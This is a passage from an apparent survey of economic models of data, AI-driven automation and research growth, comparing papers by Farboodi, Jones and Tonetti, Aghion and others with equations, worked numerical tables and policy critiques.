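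These figures also imply that data added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2003 and 2018, which seems too high. They depend on the assumption that companies that predict their sales more accurately also make better products. The estimate also cannot show that a ceiling exists, because the equation for quality already contains one. The data end in 2018, before firms began to use large language models.

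Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for research. If better forecasts help a firm choose which improvements to attempt, each success permanently raises quality, and the firm builds on it in the next period. But in their main example, the amount each improvement can add is limited. If a firm can add at most 0.02 a year, growth is 2 percent when quality is 1 and 1 percent when it is 2. They acknowledge that exponential growth needs improvements proportional to existing quality, which is Romer's assumption that φ is 1. Using data in research removes the ceiling on quality, but growth still depends on whether ideas get harder to find.

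### Data that train AI one task at a time

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, start from a different use of data. Firms train AI on records of how people do a job, and then use machines to do it. Production consists of many tasks, which the model numbers from 0 to 1, and the output of task i is

y_i = l_i + f_i D_i^η k_i

Here l_i and k_i are the workers and the capital used in the task, and each worker makes one unit. D_i is the stock of data about that task, and f_i measures how well machines can use that data. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, measures the returns to data. If η is 0.5, four times as much data makes a machine twice as productive. Workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

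The tasks combine into total output with an elasticity of substitution σ:

Y = [∫ y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

Whether a person or a machine does a task, each unit of output adds one unit of data about that task, and data never lose their value. People who do a task therefore produce data for training the machine that will replace them.

#### When machines take over every task

Farboodi and colleagues find that machines eventually take over almost everything if

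σ ≤ 1/η

To see why, compare two automated tasks, i and j. Firms allocate capital so that the ratio of their outputs is the ratio of machine productivity raised to the power σ. Since output is also what creates data, the ratio of data eventually equals the ratio of output, which gives

D_i / D_j = (f_i / f_j)^(σ/(1−ση))

Suppose machines use data twice as well in task i as in task j, and σ and η are both 0.5. The exponent is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, so the economy ends up with 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as much data about task i as about task j. Machines are then about 2.5 times as productive in task i, so task j gets about 1.6 times as much capital to make up for it, which keeps its data from falling ever further behind.

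If tasks replace each other more easily, firms concentrate on the tasks machines already do well. With η still at 0.5, raising σ to 1.5 makes the long-run data ratio 64. At σ = 2, which equals 1/η, the ratio has no limit unless machines use data equally well in both tasks. The theorem covers σ = 2, but the formula for balanced data works only below that value. When σ is above 2, data-rich tasks attract capital, which brings them more data. If tasks also differ enough in how well machines can use data, people keep a share of the tasks permanently.

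That protection disappears if data from one task help with others. For example, code written for one purpose may improve an AI system's general reasoning. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines take over in the long run for any σ, provided that data from every task benefit every other task through some chain of spillovers. But strong spillovers within a small group of tasks can delay automation elsewhere. If software data mainly improve AI for software, machines become so valuable there that firms have less reason to use them in other work.

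#### How slowly people's share of tasks falls

Even when machines eventually take over, the transition may be very slow. In the simplest case, tasks are identical with f = 1 and capital is fixed. Total output is then Y = L + K D^η, and people do a share L/Y of the tasks. The table starts with one unit each of labour, capital and data, and sets η at 0.5.

| Share of tasks people do | Data per task | Output | Periods since start |
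|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 81 | 10 | 13 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 100 | 188 |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | 1,000 | 1,984 |

People lose most of their tasks early, but the last few percent take far longer to lose. In general, their share of tasks falls as a power law, in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.5, halving the share eventually takes as long as the time already elapsed. With η at 0.2, the value Farboodi and colleagues use in simulations, it takes 15 times the elapsed time.

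The real value of η may be lower still. In the image-recognition studies that Jones and Tonetti collected, doubling the number of pictures cut errors by 5 to 6 percent. If a machine's productivity is 1 divided by its error rate, η is about 0.08. Such steeply diminishing returns to data make full automation more certain but much slower. The condition for full automation holds for any σ up to about 12, so it is almost certainly met. However, halving people's share of tasks would take almost 3,000 times as long as has already passed.

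This result applies to the distant future and assumes a fixed amount of capital. An economy that starts with a large stock of data can automate at a steady pace for some time before the slowdown begins, and more computers would speed up automation throughout.

#### Why wages stop rising

Automation raises wages by making machine output cheap, which makes the tasks that people still do more valuable, but it also lowers wages by crowding the same workers into fewer tasks. The wage depends on total output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do. This product is 1 in every row of the table, so the wage stays at 1 while output rises 500-fold. When tasks differ, wages rise at first and then level off, as long as σ is below 1/η. Workers' share of income still falls towards zero.

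If σ is above 1/η and people keep some tasks permanently, wages rise without limit. This reverses the usual argument, which holds for a given level of technology, that workers gain when machines cannot easily replace what they do. When the tasks not yet automated are hard to do without, the economy does more of them and so collects the data needed to automate them.

#### What happens when capital accumulates

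With fixed capital, the growth rate falls. In the table, output eventually rises by about 0.5 units per period, which is 5 percent when output is 10 but only 0.5 percent when it is 100. Data alone therefore do not sustain exponential growth in this model either.

The result changes when people save part of their output and invest it in machines. Data make each machine more productive, and more machines produce more data. Suppose people save a share s of output. Once machines are productive enough for wear and tear to be negligible, the stock of capital approaches s × D. Output is then about s × D^(1+η), and since output is also the flow of new data,

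dD/dt ≈ s × D^(1+η)

The growth rate of data is s × D^η, which rises as data accumulate, so the amount of data reaches infinity in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues prove this for identical tasks and argue that differences between tasks would not prevent it. They also show that it happens when households choose how much to save. Output explodes without researchers, new ideas or population growth, while wages still stagnate.

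The time left before the explosion is 1 divided by the product of η and the current growth rate of data. If data were already growing by 5 percent a year on this path, that would be 40 years with η at 0.5 and 250 years with η at 0.08. Wear and tear would make it longer. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show that the returns to data matter as much for the timing of the explosion as for the speed of automation.

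### Which assumptions make the difference

The two models disagree most visibly about whether data lose value with age. Farboodi and colleagues argue that a task stays the same, so an AI system that has learned it can always do it. This is reasonable for recognising a pedestrian or suturing a wound, but less so for preparing tax returns, because the law changes. Still, ageing data would affect their result less than one might expect. If data lost a fixed fraction of their value each year, an economy with few workers or little saving could stall once new data only replaced old. In an economy above a certain size, growth would still accelerate, because machine productivity would keep rising while the rate of loss stayed the same. Even if data lasted only one period, output would depend on capital and on the previous period's output. With η at 0.5, doubling the capital stock would eventually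 quadruple output.

Two other assumptions matter more. One is whether the benefit of data has a ceiling, and the other is whether capital can take over every task. Combining them gives four cases, here with η below about 2/3 and enough saving to cover wear and tear:

| | Benefit of data has a ceiling | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Production always needs workers | No lasting growth in output per person | Growth depends on population growth |
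| Capital can take over every task | Growth at a constant rate | Explosive growth |

The top left is the forecasting model of Farboodi and Veldkamp, and the bottom right is the automation model of Farboodi and colleagues. Changing one assumption at a time gives the other two cases. In the top right, data raise productivity by D^η and capital has an exponent of 1/3, as in Solow's theory. Output per person then grows at ηn/(2/3 − η), which is Arrow's result with machines added. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and η is 0.08, output per person grows by 0.14 percent a year. In the bottom left, data eventually stop making machines better, but the economy can still add machines without workers to run them. If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, output grows by 3 percent a year forever.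 This is the AK model from the 1980s, with automation keeping returns to capital from diminishing.

#### Whether the benefit of data has a ceiling

Farboodi and colleagues base their equation on scaling laws, which describe how the prediction errors of language models fall as developers add data. They use a simplified version in which the error is proportional to 1/D^β, where D is the amount of data and β is a positive constant. They assume that productivity is 1 divided by the error, perhaps raised to some power, and call this a substantial assumption.

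However, errors cannot fall to zero when what is being predicted is partly random. No model can always predict the next word of a text, because the writer could have chosen another. The full equation in the cited scaling study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, includes a constant for this minimum error. Suppose the error is 0.1 + 1/D^0.5, where D is the amount of data, and productivity is the inverse of the error. Productivity is then 5 with 100 units of data and 9.1 with 10,000, and it never passes 10. Without the constant, it would be 10 and then 100, and would keep rising. Unpredictable demand sets the same kind of limit in the forecasting model.

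Historical evidence also suggests that productivity has a ceiling. A minimum prediction error alone does not prove this, since a program can be useful without predicting every word. The automation model treats accumulated output much as Arrow did, and Farboodi and colleagues note that it becomes a version of his model if data from all tasks are equally useful everywhere, so Young's objection applies to it too. Centuries of ploughing did not teach farmers to make a better harness, and a perfect record of the ploughing might not have helped much. Unlike those farmers, AI systems can learn from the records of millions of people at once. That could raise the ceiling a long way, but finding a method nobody has tried still takes experiment or invention.

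#### Whether capital can take over every task

The automation model also requires f_i to be positive in every task, so that enough data always make a machine productive. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a few exceptions would change the result completely. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines can never do 10 percent of the tasks. One unit of labour spread over those tasks produces 10 units of each. Even if machines did all the other tasks without limit, total output could not exceed 100, which is 100 times what the workers would produce without machines. Growth would stop as output approached that limit, and nearly all income would go to workers. If machines could never do 50 percent of the tasks, output could rise only fourfold.

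The 10 percent may include work that machines are physically able to do, because customers might insist on a human nurse or the law might require a human judge. No amount of data about how to do these jobs would remove those requirements.

New tasks could have a similar effect. People need fewer examples than AI systems do to learn a job, so they have an advantage wherever data are scarce. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that if new tasks keep appearing, people could keep moving to them, and their work would produce the data later used to automate those tasks. How long each advantage lasts depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how useful data from older tasks are for learning the new ones. If a new kind of legal work resembles the old kind, AI may be able to do it from the start.

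#### Whether data really are a by-product

Both models assume that production creates useful data at no extra cost. This is true of self-driving cars and online shops, but much skilled work leaves few records. A lawyer's finished contract shows what the lawyer decided but not the drafts, phone calls and doubts behind it. Firms are trying to record more of this process. Farboodi and colleagues cite a report that Meta planned to log its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI.

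For tasks that AI cannot yet do, developers often pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data separately. Farboodi and colleagues call this a "cold start" problem, which ends once machines do the task well enough for firms to use them. Until then, higher economic output does not automatically bring more data. A task that is rare, private or hard to record could stay at this stage for a long time, even if machines would do it well with enough data.

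## Whether markets use too much data and too little research labour

In these models, people and firms choose how much research to do and how much data to use, and their choices may not be best for society. Economists compare these choices with those of an imaginary planner who assigns workers, machines and data to make consumers as well off as possible. The planner takes into account effects that nobody pays for, such as the help one inventor gives to the next. Four groups of modellers make this comparison, and their policy advice conflicts.

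### Too few researchers

In the model of Cong, Xie and Zhang, researchers use consumers' data to invent new varieties. The economy grows equally fast under the market and under the planner, but with the paper's main parameter values, the planner puts 20.2 percent of workers into research and the market only 5.6 percent.

Most of the gap arises because inventors collect only part of what their inventions are worth. The reward for inventing a new variety, relative to wages, is a third of what the planner would set. If inventors collected the full value, the market would put 15.0 percent of workers into research. The rest of the gap arises because each invention helps later researchers, who do not pay for it.

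### Whether the market overuses data

Cong, Xie and Zhang also conclude that the market uses four to five times as much data as the planner would. They say research firms use the extra data to make up for having too few researchers. But no firm in the model aims for a particular growth rate, and the equations suggest a different cause.

Research firms pay too little for data, just as they hire too few people. People would sell about 70 percent less data in the market economy than under the planner if incomes were the same in both. But the market economy has fewer inventions and is therefore poorer, and poorer people in this model sell more data. The market overuses data only if this second effect is larger, which depends on φ, the returns to past ideas. The table shows solutions to the model's equations for several values of φ, using the paper's values for the other parameters.

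| φ | Workers in research, market | Workers in research, planner | Market consumption relative to planner's | Market data per person relative to planner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (the paper's value) | 5.6% | 20.2% | 15% | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 16.7% | 31% | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 4.9% | 13.3% | 47% | 0.8 times |
| −2 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 68% | 0.75 times |

Even with the paper's own φ, the market uses about twice as much data as the planner, not four to five times as much. When φ is zero or below, the market uses too little data. It employs too few researchers in every row, although the shortage is much smaller when φ is −2, Jones's rough estimate for the US economy.

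Cong, Xie and Zhang advise against taxing data, and the equations support this advice. With φ at 0.85, a tax on research firms equal to the price consumers receive for their data would eventually reduce data per person by only about 10 percent, because it would also make people about 30 percent poorer. The tax would not change the share of workers in research.

They recommend subsidising innovators instead. To reach the planner's 20.2 percent, the government would have to pay about 77 percent of researchers' wages, or top up inventors' profits to about 4.3 times their market level. The profit subsidy works better because it brings data use to within 2 percent of the planner's level, while the wage subsidy leaves it about a fifth too low. Both calculations assume that the taxes that fund the subsidies don't harm the economy.

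### Who should own data

Jones and Tonetti are concerned with a different failure, which is that firms keep useful data from each other. In the numerical example in their working paper, Jones and Tonetti compare the planner's choice with three sets of rules:

| | Data sold to other firms | Consumption (planner = 100) | Well-being (planner = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 100 | 100 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 99 | 99.5 |
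| Firms own data | 13% | 90 | 92.5 |
| Government bans data sales | 0% | 49 | 39.6 |

Well-being here includes privacy and future growth. A score of 92.5 means people are as well off as they would be under the planner if they consumed 7.5 percent less. Jones and Tonetti gave somewhat different scores in a 2020 presentation (98.9, 89.2 and 34.3), but the ranking was the same.

The planner does not share everything, because people dislike losing privacy. The best share to sell is

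√(η / ((1−η)κ))

where η is the importance of data in production and κ (kappa) is the weight people put on privacy. With η at 0.06 and κ at 0.2, the share is 56 percent. Consumers who own their data sell slightly less because firms' market power lowers the price of data to 75 percent of what the planner would pay.

Firms that own data use too much of it themselves and sell too little to others. They use all of it, whatever their customers think about privacy, and they sell little for fear of losing their market to a competitor. The planner does not share this fear, because consumers can still buy a product when a new firm takes it over. Firms would sell as much as the planner wants if selling all their data gave them about a 1 percent chance each year of losing their market, instead of the example's 20 percent. If the chance were lower still, they would sell too much.

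Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data* uses Tesla as an example. If drivers owned their driving records, they could sell them to Tesla and its competitors. Tesla would charge more for its cars because it would no longer get exclusive data with each sale, but drivers could recover some of the money by selling their data.

This advantage depends on drivers being unable to promise Tesla that they will sell their data to nobody else. If they could, Tesla might buy exclusive rights, and it would matter much less who owned the data at first. Jones and Tonetti assume that drivers cannot make such promises, but real contracts could include them.

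The estimated cost of a ban may also be too high. The Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that Tesla's system might be so unusual that data from Uber and Waymo are useless to it, in which case a ban would cost nothing.

The weight on privacy is less of a weakness. Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed gave away three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. But they assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad as losing 10 percent of consumption, and they still find the ban far worse than the other rules. With η at 0.06 and a wide range of weights on privacy and risks from competition, well-being is on average 5.5 percent higher when consumers own the data than when firms do, and at worst 0.2 percent lower.

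### When to subsidise AI and when to tax it

Gersbach and colleagues study the timing of people's moves between jobs. Skilled people in their model first leave ordinary production to develop AI, and later leave AI for research. Five effects make the market's timing differ from the planner's:

| Effect | Cause | Move into AI | Move from AI to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage effect | AI firms pay developers less than they add to output | Too late | Too early |
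| Profit effect | Entrepreneurs who own AI firms receive the difference as profit | Cancels the wage effect for entrepreneurs | Cancels the wage effect for entrepreneurs |
| Knowledge spillovers | Developers' know-how helps researchers, who do not pay for it | Too late | Too early |
| Application gains | New research gives AI more to learn from | None | Too late |
| Inter-temporal spillovers | Today's ideas help tomorrow's researchers | None | Too late |

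People therefore move into AI too late. They may also leave too late, but that depends on the size of the effects, and Gersbach and colleagues have no general answer. In their numerical example, the planner puts all skilled people into AI in the first period and moves them to research in period 28. In the market, high-skilled workers move to research in period 33 and entrepreneurs in period 37.

To correct the timing, they propose three measures. The government first subsidises the price of AI, until all skilled people have moved into the sector. The subsidy rate is

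1 − (1 − ψ/θ_A) × (σ−1)/σ

where ψ is the help that developers give to researchers, θ_A is the productivity of researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI firms' products. With the example's values the formula gives 60 percent, although the paper reports 92 percent.

The second measure is a 100 percent tax on AI firms' profits, which applies throughout. Because entrepreneurs then keep no profits, they choose jobs by wages alone, as other skilled people do.

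Once all skilled people work in AI, a tax of 9.87 percent on AI sales replaces the subsidy. The tax lowers wages in AI, so people leave for research when the stock of ideas reaches about 0.95 instead of 1.08. The tax ends when nobody works in AI.

The case for this AI tax depends heavily on the model's assumptions that φ is 1 and that AI does not help researchers find ideas. If AI did help researchers, its developers would contribute more to growth, and there would be less reason to push those developers out of the sector.

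### Collecting data on the wrong tasks

In *Data-Driven Automation*, firms misallocate their machines. Each firm's output adds to data that everyone can use for free. Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that each firm is too small to benefit noticeably from the data it adds, so it considers only today's output when deciding where to use its machines.

Suppose there is four times as much data about one task as about another, and η is 0.5. A machine is then twice as productive in the data-rich task, so it also creates twice as many new records there. But records about the data-poor task may be more valuable. Their relative value depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

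| σ | Value of a record about the data-poor task, relative to one about the data-rich task | What the planner changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | Moves machines to the data-poor task |
| 2 | 2 times | Nothing |
| 3 | The same | Moves machines to the data-rich task |

When tasks are hard to substitute, the data-poor task limits total output, so learning to do it better is worth some lost production now. When they are easy to substitute, the economy gains more by building on what machines already do well. The market gets the balance right only if σ equals 1/η. Given the rough estimate of η from image recognition, σ is almost certainly below 1/η, so the market probably collects too little data on data-poor tasks.

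Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove this for an economy with two groups of tasks and no workers. In their simulations with workers and σ below 1/η, the planner automates faster than the market. The planner maximises output without considering how people share it, so workers might not welcome the faster automation.

### Where the advice conflicts

| | Main failure | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cong, Xie and Zhang | Too few researchers, too much data | Subsidise innovators and do not tax data |
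| Jones and Tonetti | Firms share too little data | Let consumers own data and do not ban sales |
| Gersbach and colleagues | People move into AI, and probably out of it, too late | Subsidise AI at first, tax its profits, and later tax its sales |
| Farboodi, Koh and Xia | Firms ignore the future value of data | Usually, shift machines to data-poor tasks |

The most direct conflict is between Cong, Xie and Zhang, who find that the economy uses too much data, and Jones and Tonetti, who find that it uses too little. Cong, Xie and Zhang attribute the disagreement to the lasting benefit of data in research. A simpler explanation is γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Jones and Tonetti in effect set γ to 1, so people sell the same amount of data whether they are rich or poor. With γ at 1, the market uses too little data in Cong, Xie and Zhang's model as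 well. Their claim of overuse therefore requires both a γ well above 1 and a high φ, and the evidence for a high φ is weaker.

The two groups also disagree about whether firms hoard data. In Cong, Xie and Zhang's model, firms that can resell old data sell more than a social planner would choose, unless the threat from new competitors is extreme. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms sell too little because that threat is large. Industries probably differ here. A carmaker risks more by selling its driving records to a competitor than to a road-repair company.

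Cong, Xie and Zhang would increase inventors' profits more than fourfold, while Gersbach and colleagues would tax away all of AI firms' profits. In the first model, people pay for research only because of the profits it brings. In the second, the five AI firms already exist and have no start-up costs to recover, so the tax doesn't discourage anyone from founding one. Real AI companies spend heavily before they sell anything, as in Chang and colleagues' model, so a 100 percent tax on profits would remove their reason to start.

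A research subsidy could also cancel out the AI tax. Cong, Xie and Zhang count people who do computing for research as research labour, so a subsidy on research wages might go to some of the people the AI tax is meant to move.

None of the four papers tests its policy advice against real outcomes. The finding that markets employ too few researchers is the most robust, since it also holds in Romer's model and for every φ in the table above, but it comes only from models. No direct evidence supports the AI tax or the advice on data-poor tasks. As evidence for consumer ownership, Jones and Tonetti cite Miller and Tucker's finding that more people take genetic tests when privacy rules let them control who else sees the results. This suggests that control makes people more willing to provide data, but it does not show that they would then sell the data to many competing firms, the source of most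 of the estimated gain.

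## Automating the tasks of research

If an economy has too few researchers, machines could do some of their work. Research consists of many tasks, such as reading earlier papers, choosing a question, running experiments and analysing the results. Machines took over some research tasks long ago, and Aghion and colleagues give the examples of typing papers, fetching articles from libraries and sequencing genomes. They treat AI as the latest step in this process and ask what happens to growth as machines do a larger share of the tasks.

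### How automation speeds up growth

Suppose machines do a share β of research tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the ideas production function becomes

dA/dt = θ K^β L^(1−β) A^φ

Here K is the capital used in research, including the computers that run AI, L is the number of researchers and φ is the returns to past ideas. The number of researchers grows with the population, at n. Capital grows with total output, at g + n. For steady growth, research inputs must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), so β(g + n) + (1−β)n = (1−φ)g, and therefore

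g = n / (1−φ−β)

This is the formula for data that grow with output, with β in place of ξ. The two cases match because faster growth brings more data and more machines, but not more people.

The table shows growth in output per person when the population grows by 1 percent a year:

| φ | No automation | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 10% | Explodes |
| −1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
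| −2 | 0.33% | 0.38% | 0.42% | 0.5% |

If the stock of ideas and the number of research machines both double, the number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of 2^(β+φ). When β + φ is above 1, that number more than doubles while the stock only doubles, so the growth rate rises. Faster growth brings more machines, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite in finite time. With φ at 0.3, this explosion happens once machines do more than 70 percent of research tasks. With φ at −1, it doesn't happen even if machines do every task, because ideas get harder to find faster than the extra machines can make up for.

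Whether φ would stay the same if machines did the research may depend on why it is low. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why it might be. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before contributing. AI could ease this, since it can absorb far more of the existing literature than a person. The other is that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, and write that AI may be better at fishing but "it would not change what is in the pond".

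The outlook also changes if machines take over the production of goods. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do, and let ideas make machines as well as workers more productive. Growth then explodes if

β > (1−α)(1−φ)

With φ at −1 and fully automated research, it is enough for machines to do more than half of production. With φ at −2, they have to do more than two thirds. If machines do everything in both sectors, growth explodes whatever φ is. (Charles Jones's annotated copy of the paper credits Philip Trammell with finding a mistake in the published proof and correcting it. It also links to an "elegant" proof by ChatGPT.)

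### Weak links in research

Laboratories often can't make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, although everything above assumes they can. A biologist with time for only ten experiments can test only ten hypotheses, even if AI generates a thousand. Aghion and colleagues therefore consider an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1 the natural case for research.

If σ is 0.5 and machines with unlimited computing power take over half of all research tasks, the researchers concentrate on the other half. This has the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers, and adding more machines cannot raise it further. As with any one-off increase in research, growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate unless φ is 1. If φ is 0.3, the stock of ideas ends up about seven times as large as it would otherwise have been. If φ is −2, it ends up about 1.6 times as large.

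Automation can raise long-run growth if it never stops. If machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows by an extra q/(1−σ) a year. If q is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, the extra growth is 2 percent. Population growth of 1 percent brings the total to 3 percent, and dividing by 1−φ, with φ at 0.3, gives economic growth of 4.3 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent without automation. With a fixed number of researchers, the economy would still grow by 2.9 percent a year.

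This works only if the supply of machines keeps up with automation and machines can eventually do every task. When φ is −2, output grows too slowly to equip all the newly automated tasks, so machines become the scarce input and growth rises only to 0.5 percent, the same as if research were fully automatic.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify weak links for the whole economy. As in Farboodi and colleagues' automation model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. New ideas make machines better at their tasks much faster than they make people better at theirs, so firms gradually switch to machines.

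They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. This is because better machines for the same tasks soon bring little benefit when the other tasks hold back output.

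The weak point of this history is the measure of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how fast tasks were automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their simplest calculation for the future asks what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs. Output rises by a factor of

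(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely is perhaps a third of the economy, and making it unlimited would raise output by 18 percent. If σ were 0.5, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent, and if σ were 0.75, output would more than triple.

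The 18 percent figure underestimates the eventual effect because the calculation assumes that the displaced workers, who earned half of all pay in the example, stay idle. If they moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent. The calculation also leaves out any effect of cheaper thinking on research.

The full simulations include research, with φ at −2 and population growth of 1 percent. Automation produces ideas, and the ideas make further automation worthwhile. There are two main scenarios:

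| | Advantage of machines over people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues the history of private business | 3.6 points a year | Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| The whole economy behaves like the computer industry | 9.5 points a year | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only if machines eventually do every task. If people always keep 3 percent of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, growth still speeds up for decades. But it eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.2 percent a year by the model's equations.

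In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to research. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come considerably earlier than Jones does, and growth to be more than twice as fast by 2040 as in his fastest scenario. The model's results have also changed considerably between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. The late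 March 2026 version still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

A more important limitation is that the model automates research at the same pace as everything else. Its laboratories buy the same mix of goods as consumers do, so AI cannot take over research before it takes over nursing and plumbing. If research is easier to automate than the average job, new ideas could come faster well before the rest of the economy speeds up. But the first table shows that this would help less than one might hope when φ is −2.

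### More computing power per researcher

Nobody has measured β for research as a whole, but economists can estimate how much capital AI-based research uses. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, did so for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. They collected the computing costs and performance of 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publication records.

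Their ideas production function gives capital and labour separate exponents, β and γ, which need not add up to 1. The growth rate of ideas is then

g = n (β+γ) / (1−φ−β)

US universities spent about 6 percent of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software in 2020. Besiroglu and colleagues find that research with deep learning is about five times as capital-intensive. With their illustrative values of 0.5 for φ and 0.4 for γ, raising the share of capital in research spending from 6 to 30 percent increases growth from 0.9 to 1.7 percent a year in an economy with 1 percent population growth. They themselves estimate a similar increase if deep learning spread through all US research, with productivity growing 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

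With φ at −2, the same change would raise growth by about 40 percent instead of almost doubling it. Image recognition is also an unusually favourable case because a computer can run the whole experiment, whereas more computing power does not speed up a chemical reaction. Besiroglu and colleagues tried other elasticities of substitution and found that their results held, but only for computational experiments like this.

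### AI as a researcher's assistant

AI can also help researchers without replacing them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) models three kinds of help. In the first, AI warns researchers about dead ends. This multiplies the benefit of having more researchers, so growth is steady only if the number of researchers is constant, and explodes if it keeps rising.

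In the second, one group of researchers improves AI and another produces all other ideas, and each group benefits from the work of the other. Let φ_M be the returns to past AI technology. On a balanced growth path,

(1−φ) g_A = λ (g_M + n)

(1−φ_M) g_M = λ (g_A + n)

Almeida and colleagues take 1−φ = 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy and 1−φ_M = 0.4 from the semiconductor industry. They set λ, which allows for duplicated research, at 0.8. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, AI technology grows by 5.2 percent a year and other ideas by 1.6 percent.

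Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent and that AI may not be enough to speed up growth indefinitely. But by their own numbers, AI makes ideas grow six times as fast as the 0.26 percent a year they would grow without it. An explosion is also closer than they suggest. Growth explodes in the model when (1−φ)(1−φ_M) is less than λ². With their numbers, the product is 1.24 and λ² is 0.64. If AI improved as readily as chip density, for which 1−φ is 0.2, the product would be 0.62 and growth would explode.

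They also find that if the number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas shrinks by 1.6 percent a year. This cannot be right, because nothing in their equations destroys ideas. Fewer researchers would find fewer new ideas, so growth would fall towards zero but not below it.

In the third version, AI helps researchers find and combine earlier work, which raises φ itself. Almeida and colleagues let φ rise with the logarithm of M/A, the ratio of AI technology to other ideas. If AI technology grows fast enough, φ reaches 1 and even a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth. The equation is hard to use because the units for AI technology and ideas are arbitrary. Counting AI technology in units half as large would double M/A and raise φ by 0.7. In simulations with US data, growth first rises sharply and then drops as population growth declines.

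### Knowledge that only AI can read

Some patterns may be too large or complicated for any person to grasp. In *Artificial Intelligence, Knowledge Spillovers, and Growth*, Bao, Yang and colleagues divide existing knowledge into a part that people can understand and a part that only AI can use. AI makes researchers more productive with the first part and draws new ideas from the second with almost no human help. Both effects raise growth, and the growth lasts because each effect is proportional to the existing stock of knowledge, which is Romer's assumption that φ is 1.

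The two effects can change research employment in opposite directions. When AI makes researchers more productive, hiring them becomes more attractive. When AI finds ideas alone, people can expect to be richer in future even with fewer researchers, so they have less reason to give up goods today for research. Bao and colleagues find that the share of workers in research may fall even when a planner sets it. In their model, markets already employ too few researchers, and AI can worsen the shortage because more of each discovery's benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Bao and colleagues suggest subsidies for research firms.

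Their main example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, a task they say would have taken people about 800 years. But Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who examined the structures found them "mostly junk". This shows why counting AI's proposals exaggerates its contribution to knowledge, though it doesn't refute the model. Someone still has to check which proposals are useful, and in this model that work takes no time.

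### When more automation slows growth

Unlike in the models above, automation can lower growth in the model from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), because AI changes what kind of research firms choose to do.

Inventors in this model combine existing ideas. Edison, for example, combined his electric lamp with the idea of a gas distribution network. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often, but a success adds more to knowledge and creates more opportunities for later research. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones.

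A firm that succeeds has a monopoly until another firm makes a better product. This gives firms a reason to avoid distant combinations, which open up opportunities that attract competitors who may soon take over the market. AI strengthens this threat by making competitors faster. At first, automation leads firms to attempt more ambitious combinations, but beyond some point they return to safer ones.

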